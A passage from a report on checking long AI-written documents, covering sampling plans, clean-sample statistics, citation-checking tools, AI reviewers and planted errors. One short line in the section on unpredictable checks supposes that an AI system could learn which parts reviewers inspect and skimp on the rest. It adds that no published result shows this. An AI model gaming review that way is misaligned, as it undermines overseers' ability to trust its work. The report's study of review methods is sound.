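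The plan can also do worse than an even split if the reviewer is wrong about where the errors are. In this example, if the tables had six errors and the references three, spending 40 minutes on the references and 20 on the tables would catch 5.1 errors, compared with 5.7 for an even split. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) shows that the plan that looks best to the searcher isn't always the one most likely to find the object. Hong also proves that the searcher's chance of success approaches 100% as the search goes on, provided the searcher hasn't ruled out the true location from the start. Extra time therefore won't help reviewers find errors in an appendix they assume has none.

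### Sampling every region

Reviewers rarely know the error rates in a new document, so they need to learn them while checking. Financial auditors have a similar problem with accounts. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), auditors examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. They may sort the rest into groups of similar items and take a sample from each, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. Every item in a group should have a chance of selection.

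A reviewer can treat each region of the document as a group, or *stratum*, and sample it at its own rate. In the following plan, the reviewer checks the whole summary, uses most of the remaining checks on the references and the appendix, and takes small random samples from the main text and the tables. The errors in this example are hypothetical.

| Region | Claims | Checks | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
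|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main text | 120 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Tables | 60 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| References | 60 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Appendix | 40 | 15 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Whole report | 300 | 83 | 5 | | 18.7 |

The reviewer checked one in ten claims in the main text, so the one error found there represents about ten. The reviewer checked half of the references, so each error found there represents two. Adding these numbers gives an estimate of the errors in the whole report, including those in claims that nobody checked.

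Ignoring the sampling rates can make the estimated total number of errors badly wrong. The habitual reviewer expects to find 3.4 errors in 83 checks, an error rate of 4.1%. Applying that rate to all 300 claims gives an estimate of about 12 errors instead of 18. A reviewer who checked only the references and the appendix would overestimate the total at 30, because those sections have a 10% error rate.

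The weighted estimate is right on average, but any single result is imprecise. The estimate would have been 8.7 if the reviewer had found no errors in the main text, and 28.7 if the reviewer had found two. An estimate like this can show that a report needs much more work, but it can't distinguish 15 errors from 20.

The extra samples reduce the expected value of the errors caught only slightly, from 10.3 under the plan that never looks at the main text or the tables to 9.3, counting a summary error as ten. They also give the reviewer some chance of discovering that the assumed error rates are wrong. If three of the 12 main-text claims turned out to be false, for example, the reviewer should stop believing that the error rate there is 4%, because at that rate such a result would happen only about 1% of the time. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors who find more misstatements than expected to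 revise their risk assessments and reconsider their other tests.

An error in one region of a document suggests that the region has others, because the same cause may have produced them. The reviewer should therefore check that region more after finding an error, whereas in the box problem the search ends once the object is found.

The US Internal Revenue Service also needs both to catch errors and to estimate how many there are. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that it runs two separate kinds of audit. One targets tax returns that look likely to be wrong, to collect unpaid tax. The other examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide.

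Henderson and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both collect money and estimate the national total. Methods that always chose the most suspicious returns collected plenty of money, but their estimates were substantially biased. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias. The team also designed a method that selects returns at random but favours suspicious ones, then weights each result according to the return's chance of being selected. This method collected a comparable amount and gave unbiased estimates, though they varied more from one sample to the next.

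### Why the checks should be unpredictable

Random checks are also useful when the writer can learn what reviewers look at. A contractor who knows that a client reads only the summary can put less effort into the appendix. An AI system might learn something similar during training, although no published result seems to show this.

Lidbetter analyses a version of the box problem in which an opponent chooses the hiding place to make the search as long as possible. If the searcher never opens a particular box, the opponent can hide the object there. A good searcher therefore leaves no box out, and also searches in an unpredictable order. When every box takes the same time to search, one of the best strategies is to arrange the boxes in a circle, pick a random starting point and search them in order from there.

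If some boxes take longer to search than others, but things are equally easy to find in all of them, the opponent should favour the slower boxes in proportion to their search times. In a document, these would be claims whose sources are long or hard to obtain. Most writers aren't trying to hide errors, so planning every review around an opponent would be wasteful. But a few checks chosen by a random number generator after the draft is finished give the writer a reason to take care everywhere.

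### What a clean sample proves

If 5% of the claims in a very large set are wrong, the chance that a reviewer checks *k* of them at random and finds no errors is 0.95^*k*. This falls below 5% at *k* = 59. A reviewer who checks 59 random claims and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. For low error rates, the number of error-free checks needed is roughly three divided by the rate, which here gives 60.

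A short list needs fewer checks, because each one uses up a noticeable share of the claims. In a list of 60 references, an error rate of 5% means three wrong entries. If the reviewer checks 38 of them, the chance of missing all three is

(22 × 21 × 20) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 4.5%

With 37 checks it would be 5.2%, so 38 is the minimum. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) use the same kind of calculation in *More Claims, Less Evidence* to work out what a partial check reveals about an AI-written text.

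It is easy to read too much into a clean sample. Even after 38 clean checks, one or two of the other 22 references could well be wrong. If exactly one of the 60 references were wrong, the reviewer would miss it 37% of the time. The habitual reviewer's three checks provide almost no evidence about the rest of the list. If six of the 60 references were wrong, all three checked would still be correct about 72% of the time.

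The numbers also depend on a check always exposing an error. If it does so only 70% of the time, the reviewer needs 85 clean checks instead of 59 to rule out a 5% error rate in a very large set.

A clean sample from the whole report doesn't vouch for each of its parts. In the invented report, 54 clean checks chosen at random from all 300 claims would rule out an overall error rate of 5%. To rule it out in each region separately, the reviewer would need 173:

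| Region | Claims | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20 | 19 |
| Main text | 120 | 47 |
| Tables | 60 | 38 |
| References | 60 | 38 |
| Appendix | 40 | 31 |

With 83 checks, the reviewer can't get this level of assurance everywhere and has to choose where it matters most.

The same number of checks gives a reviewer less assurance about a longer document. Bańka and Chudziak consider a reviewer who initially thinks a text is equally likely to contain no errors or exactly two. If the text has ten claims and five random checks find no errors, the reviewer can be about 82% sure that it has none. If the text has 80 claims, the same result raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. To be at least 80% sure, the reviewer would have to check five of the ten claims, or 40 of the 80.

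A writer can therefore make a flawed text more likely to pass by adding true statements. With two errors and five checks, a text with ten claims passes 22% of the time, and a text with 80 claims passes 88% of the time. Bańka and Chudziak got nearly the same figures when they simulated the checks using claims from two fact-checking datasets. The simulation assumed perfect checkers and used artificial texts, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how people review real reports. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the length of the text, as it probably does when an AI system writes more of the same kind of material.

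### Does sampling work for a single document?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that it doesn't. The paper studies the rules on AI use in New York's courts and compares AI-written legal documents with *technology-assisted review*, in which software searches a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted that technology for over a decade, partly because lawyers can measure its accuracy on a sample. The collection is fixed, people can establish the right answer for each sampled document at a reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

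Williams argues that an AI-written document is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set, so "statistical methods do not apply" and a judgement about one document doesn't carry over to another.

If a reviewer finds no errors in 38 references from one report, that is little evidence about the next report, which may have a different subject or come from an updated model. To draw conclusions about the AI system, the reviewer would need to check a sample of its drafts. Lijo calculates that 352 error-free drafts would be needed to show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.85%. The drafts would all have to involve the same kind of task.

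But a reviewer who only wants to know about one report doesn't need to treat it as a sample of anything. Its 60 references are a fixed collection, like the documents in a lawsuit. The randomness comes from the reviewer's choice of which ones to check, so the calculation for the 38 references doesn't depend on how the AI system produced them. It works even for a report that is the only one of its kind.

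The method requires a list of claims to sample from. References are already numbered, but two people might divide the same paragraph into four claims or seven. The reviewer can sample sentences or table cells instead, but should choose the unit before seeing the results. Some statements in a legal argument may also have no agreed right answer, so an error rate for them wouldn't mean much.

Williams's objection about standards is harder to answer. A low error rate may be acceptable in a search through a million emails, but a single fabricated case in a court filing can lead to sanctions. The model rule that New York judges may adopt requires people to ensure that their filings contain no fabricated cases. A clean sample can't establish that, so a lawyer has to look up every case. This is feasible because each lookup is quick, and the lawyer can still use sampling for slower questions, such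 as whether each case supports the argument.

### What sampling can't find

A sample of a document's claims won't include any the writer left out, however large the sample is. The PCAOB warns auditors that they can't find missing items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for instance, they can sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts as a sale.

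Reviewers can do the same if they have a suitable list from outside the report. They could pick ten of the documents the AI system received and check whether the report covers their main findings, or go through the client's questions and check whether it answers them. Often there is no such list. Williams gives the example of a legal brief that omits an important precedent, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the research.

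Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single disastrous error. If one of the 300 claims in the invented report contained such an error, a reviewer who checked 83 claims at random would miss it 72% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would have to check 285. The reviewer should first check all the claims that could do the most damage if wrong, such as drug doses or the total cost of a project, and then sample the rest. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous claim, which requires at least reading the parts of the report that people tend to skip.

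## Which ways of directing attention to neglected parts have been tested?

Journals have tried to change how reviewers work by training them, reminding them, giving them set questions to answer and bringing in specialists. Researchers have also built software to do some of the checking. Few tests of these methods recorded which parts of a document reviewers looked at, so most of the evidence is about whether reviews improved or more errors were found.

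### Training and reminders

In the *BMJ* trial by Schroter and colleagues, some reviewers attended a workshop and others worked through a self-taught package. According to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes reform in scientific publishing, both groups found significantly more major errors after training than untrained reviewers did. Six months later, the benefit had disappeared. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests that repeated sessions or a longer course might make the skills last.

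*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled five comparisons of training with normal practice, involving 616 reviewers. Training had no effect on the quality of their reviews, but the results varied between trials and the confidence interval was wide, so some kinds of training may still help.

Training might not lead reviewers to check many more references, even if it improved their reviews in general. Trained *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained ones 109, a difference that could easily be chance. If reviewers don't spend more time, they can check more references only by doing less of something else. The trial rated reviews on a scale that, at least in its latest version, has no item for checking references or supplements, so the ratings might not have reflected an improvement there.

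Longer, more personal training doesn't seem to work either. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive the usual written guidance, either alone or with a mentor. An experienced reviewer served as the mentor and discussed each of their first three reviews with them. The mentored reviewers' later reviews were no better, though a trial with only 46 reviewers could have failed to detect a small benefit.

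Reminders are more specific because they tell reviewers what to look for. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of such reminders. In one, described in the protocol *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, reviewers received a list of the ten most important items that reports of clinical trials often leave out, with a short explanation and a request to check for each item. The reminders made little or no difference to how complete the published reports were.

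Bruce and colleagues also found no clear benefit from giving reviewers a longer reporting checklist. They estimated an improvement of 0.19 standard deviations in the quality of the final paper, but the confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so a useful effect is still possible.

### Set questions and specialist reviewers

In August 2022, the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review form at 220 journals. In *Structured peer review* (2024), Malički and Mehmani, who had helped write the questions, analysed 214 reviews from 23 of the journals. Although the questions were optional, 92% of reviewers answered all nine.

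About half of the reviewers also pasted in what looked like an ordinary review, which shows what they would have addressed without the questions. These reviews covered a median of four of the nine topics. For example, only 17 of the 105 asked the authors to state specific limitations. Asking set questions therefore seems to get reviewers to comment on topics they would otherwise skip.

Reviewers could answer the eight open questions without checking much, since they could simply write "yes". Their answers to all eight had a median total length of only 161 words. Two reviewers of the same paper gave at least partly matching answers about its statistics just 52% of the time. The pilot had no randomised control group and didn't measure how many errors reviewers found.

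None of the nine questions was about supplements or whether the references were correct. Malički and Mehmani's revised set includes a question about whether the literature section is up to date and appropriate, but this will mostly prompt reviewers to suggest missing works, as they already do. A question such as "Which five references did you open, and did they support the text?" would be harder to answer without checking, but the pilot included nothing like it.

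Another approach is to make one person responsible for the neglected part. Bruce and colleagues found two randomised trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal, in which some papers got an extra reviewer for the statistics. The extra reviewer raised the quality of the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). With an effect of that size, the average paper with a statistical reviewer would score higher than about 72% of papers without one.

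This is the most encouraging result for any change to human review, but it comes from one journal, one research team and 105 papers. The papers also had an extra reviewer, so some of the benefit may have come from having another reader.

In *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*, Day, Schriger and colleagues (2002) examined what methodology reviewers comment on. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had begun sending every research article to one of two methodology reviewers as well as to regular reviewers. About 45% of the regular reviewers' comments were unrelated to methods or statistics. The methodology reviewers concentrated on methods, statistics and how the results were presented, and often contradicted the regular reviewers about the methods.

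Most of the regular reviewers didn't know that a specialist would also read the paper, so the study can't show whether people check less when they know someone else is responsible. They might, since some reviewers in the trial registry survey didn't look at the registry because they assumed the journal had. An organisation could assign someone to check only the references or the appendix, but these studies tested such assignments only for methods and statistics.

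### Software that looks up references

Software can look up every reference, however dull the list. Badalova and Mayr also ran four other tools on the 104 references they used to test RefChecker:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
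| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

A reviewer using RefChecker would still have to check the 68 references it flagged, which is about a third less work than checking all 104. False alarms would be more of a nuisance in a document with fewer fake references. At the same false-alarm rate, a list of 60 references with one fake would produce about 30 false alarms, and a reviewer might start dismissing flags without looking.

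HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the good ones, so in this test it did no better than chance. The test may have been unfair to HalRef, which was designed for papers in one conference's format. The sample was also small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. The tools often made mistakes because they misread the PDF or their databases had no record of a real source.

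General-purpose chatbots can also detect invented references. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) took 100 references from student dissertations, replaced ten with invented ones, altered details in another ten, and asked two chatbots to look up all 100. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title resembled that of a real paper. The chatbots detected only some of the ten altered references. Ali and Elawady don't say how many of the 80 untouched references the chatbots wrongly flagged, so we can't tell how much work they would save.

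### Software that compares claims with sources

Detecting quotation errors requires different software. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, tested whether language models could do it. They first gave the models the paragraph containing the citation and the whole cited article. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught 55 of 220 errors (25%).

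They then split the task into steps closer to what a careful person would do. A program picked out the sentence with the citation and found the five most relevant sentences in the cited article, and the model compared the claim with those. This caught 113 of the 220 errors (51%). But overall accuracy was 69% with both methods, so the second method must have wrongly flagged about as many more good citations as it caught additional errors.

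A program that catches half of the errors may still do better than a person. It checks every citation, so *a* is 1, and its *r* is about 0.51. A reviewer who recognised nine in ten misquotations would have to check 57% of the citations to catch as many, and the fabricated references suggest that few reviewers check nearly that many.

The program's flags don't reliably measure how many citations are wrong. When Sarol and colleagues ran it on 2,898 citations of well-known medical papers, it flagged 34%, about twice the pooled error rate from human audits. Some of that gap must come from false alarms. People also often disagreed about the right answers in the test set (kappa 0.31), which limits how well any program could score. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

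### AI checkers and AI reviewers

Bianchi and colleagues built their checker from two AI models, one to find mistakes and one to weed out false alarms. Its 60% detection rate comes from 90 mistakes that they planted in copies of five of their own papers:

| Type of planted mistake | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Formulas and mathematics | 66.7% |
| Tables and figures | 61.9% |
| Statements in the text | 55.9% |
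| References to another equation, table or figure | 53.8% |

The differences between types are small for a sample of this size. The planted mistakes were in various sections, but Bianchi and colleagues report the results only by type, so we don't know whether the checker does worse on appendices.

The researchers examined a sample of the checker's flags on published papers and considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious. The checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as serious, so a reviewer who read only the flags it marked as serious would have missed the other 24 (28%).

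An AI reviewer also criticises a paper's methods and reasoning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the human reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could open the supplements, figures and computer code as well as the main text, and each model wrote up to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from people and models.

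The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36.2% for the worst. The limit of five may have helped the models, because people also listed minor points, and this lowered their share. All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer.

The models did examine material that people neglect. In 28 comments, the scientists praised a model for reading the code. For instance, GPT-5.2 found that a paper's equations and its algorithm described a calculation differently. The scientist who rated this was impressed and said that reading code took too long to do regularly.

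But the models also lost track of material spread over several files. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper, sometimes in a supplement. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues think this happens because a model that runs out of room for what it has read summarises it and drops details. Someone therefore has to check an AI reviewer's claim that something is missing.

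Using several AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. Three models together raised only 46% of the specific criticisms that people did. However, 26% of the models' criticisms were ones no person had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Because models' criticisms overlap, an editor who used capture–recapture on two AI reviews would tend to underestimate the number of errors.

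Newer models have since replaced the three in this study, but newer versions don't necessarily do much better. On a benchmark Kim and colleagues built from the same kind of data, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the best human criticisms, compared with 38.4% for Opus 4.5.

### Finding what is missing

AI judges are bad at noticing omissions in clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with 293 notes that each had one known fact removed, and 112 complete versions. The judge had the transcript of the consultation and rated each version of a note separately. Eight versions of the judge rated the incomplete note lower than the complete one 50% to 63% of the time, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%. When the researchers had added or altered a fact instead, the judges rated the changed note lower 79% to 94% of the time.

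The researchers tried rewording the question, asking it eight times and combining the answers, and letting a program rewrite the prompt. None of these produced a useful detector. Asking the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy made it flag more notes, but many of the additional notes it flagged were complete.

Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The list replaces the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones like "Does the note mention the allergy?"

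| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once whether the note is accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Ask for a score eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the last method misses most omissions. If 15 of 100 notes had an omission, close to the share that Fox and colleagues found with commercial AI scribes, the method would flag only five or six of those 15, along with about five complete notes.

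The method also depends on a well-chosen list of facts. A cruder version, with about 62 facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a good note omits much of what people say. Both of the better methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, for example in the diagnosis but not under the examination. The researchers also had to change the cut-offs for flagging a note when they moved from the test set to notes from real products.

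Lists helped the AI judges but not the peer reviewers in the reminder trials. This may be because the reviewers got the same ten items for every paper and didn't have to record an answer for each, while the AI judges used a list made for each document and gave a verdict on every item. None of these studies tested the AI judges' procedure with people.

### Telling reviewers how reliable the draft is

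Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the drafter too much, using an AI reviewer and short AI-written financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings. It was told that a lookup took three minutes and that letting an error through would waste ten hours.

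Lijo put a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs and told the reviewer one of three things:

| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookup (of 40) | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 0 | 0% |
| An error rate of 3% | 29 | 22.5% |
| An error rate of 3%, with a warning to treat this as unverified | 26 or more | 17.5% |

The false 3% rate reduced checking by about 21 minutes per brief, but the extra errors led to an average loss of 135 minutes. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so all of the harm came from checking less. The false rate therefore lowered *a* but did not change *r*.

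The warning did little good. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. That was reasonable if the 3% was right, because with these costs a full check becomes worthwhile only at 4.5%. The warning gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the 3% but no better number to use. Leaving out an unreliable figure may work better than warning people about it. Lijo cites a study of AI code reviewers by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored the reviewers' ability to find problems, but a warning didn't.

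The experiment tested one AI model and no people. The instructions stated the costs, and the model mostly did the arithmetic. Each review was also a separate session, so the reviewer couldn't learn from experience that the drafts had more errors than stated. People who review drafts every week could learn this, at least about the parts they check, as the participants in Lau and Huang's experiment seem to have done. A false error rate might therefore harm people's checking less than it harmed the model's, or the harm might fade.

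### Do flags draw people away from the rest?

All of these tools give the reviewer a list of suspicious places. A reviewer who has worked through the list may feel finished and check the unflagged text less carefully than they would have without the tool. Whether this matters depends on how much the tool catches.

Suppose a report has 20 errors and a reviewer working alone would find 30% of them, or six. Assume that the reviewer corrects every error the tool flags, and that false alarms take no time:

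| Share of errors the tool flags | Errors caught if the reviewer checks only the flags | Errors caught if the reviewer also reviews the rest as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 12 | 14.4 |

A reviewer who relies entirely on a tool does better than with no tool if it catches more errors than they would have, and worse if it catches fewer. The risk is greatest for errors the tool can't detect. For example, a program that looks up references will never flag a missing section, so if it draws a reviewer's attention away from omissions, it does nothing to make up for the ones they miss.

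Doctors who read breast scans have faced the same problem. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues showed 20 readers 60 sets of scans with a computer's marks on suspicious areas. Another 19 readers saw the same scans without the marks. The scans included 30 cancers, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the computer had got half of the cancers wrong. The readers with marks found a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the computer had failed to mark properly.

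This suggests that flags can draw people away from unflagged areas. But the computer failed much more often than it would in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show that flags do more harm than good overall. The researchers also tested the second group later, and its readers may have differed in other ways.

Highlighting can help reviewers if it marks the text most likely to need changing. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with different kinds of highlighting. Participants worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights marked the words that programmers were most likely to need to change. Highlighting the words the AI model was least sure of gave no benefit over plain code, so a model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to where a reviewer should look. The experiment did not use long reports,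 where unhighlighted text can run to a hundred pages.

### Source checks in clinical trials

Clinical trials have the most organised system for checking a document against its sources. The organisation running a trial sends monitors to the participating hospitals to compare the trial's data with patients' medical records. Checking everything is expensive, so in many trials the monitors now concentrate on the hospitals and data where an error would do the most harm.

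In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 trials to extensive monitoring visits or to visits based on risk. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site. Independent auditors later examined the records of 1,618 patients and found major problems about equally often under both approaches.

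Most of the extra checking made no difference that the auditors could detect, which is encouraging for someone with little time to check a long report. But neither approach worked very well, because the auditors found at least one major problem in about six in ten patients. Monitors also had a protocol that told them which data mattered, and someone reviewing an AI-written report may have to work that out alone.

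### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real weapon, so their software sometimes adds a picture of one to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener misses it, the software alerts them. This keeps weapons from seeming too rare to look for and lets supervisors see which screeners miss them.

There is some evidence that practice with common targets and immediate feedback helps people find rare ones. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. The exception was to interrupt the search with short periods of this practice. People then continued to search well when targets were rare again and there was no feedback.

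An organisation could do the same with documents by adding a fake reference or a wrong figure to some of the drafts it sends for approval. It could put these errors in the reference list and the appendix, where reviewers look least. A reviewer who looks up one reference in ten would miss about nine in ten of the fakes and would soon find out.

The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who practise on conspicuous errors may get good at finding only those. Making them realistic is difficult. In one part of Lijo's experiment, a reviewer with a limited number of lookups caught 89% of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company in the same brief, perhaps because the same number then appeared twice. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

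Someone also has to remember to remove any planted error the reviewer misses, because the error is in the draft itself, whereas the fake weapon was never in the bag.
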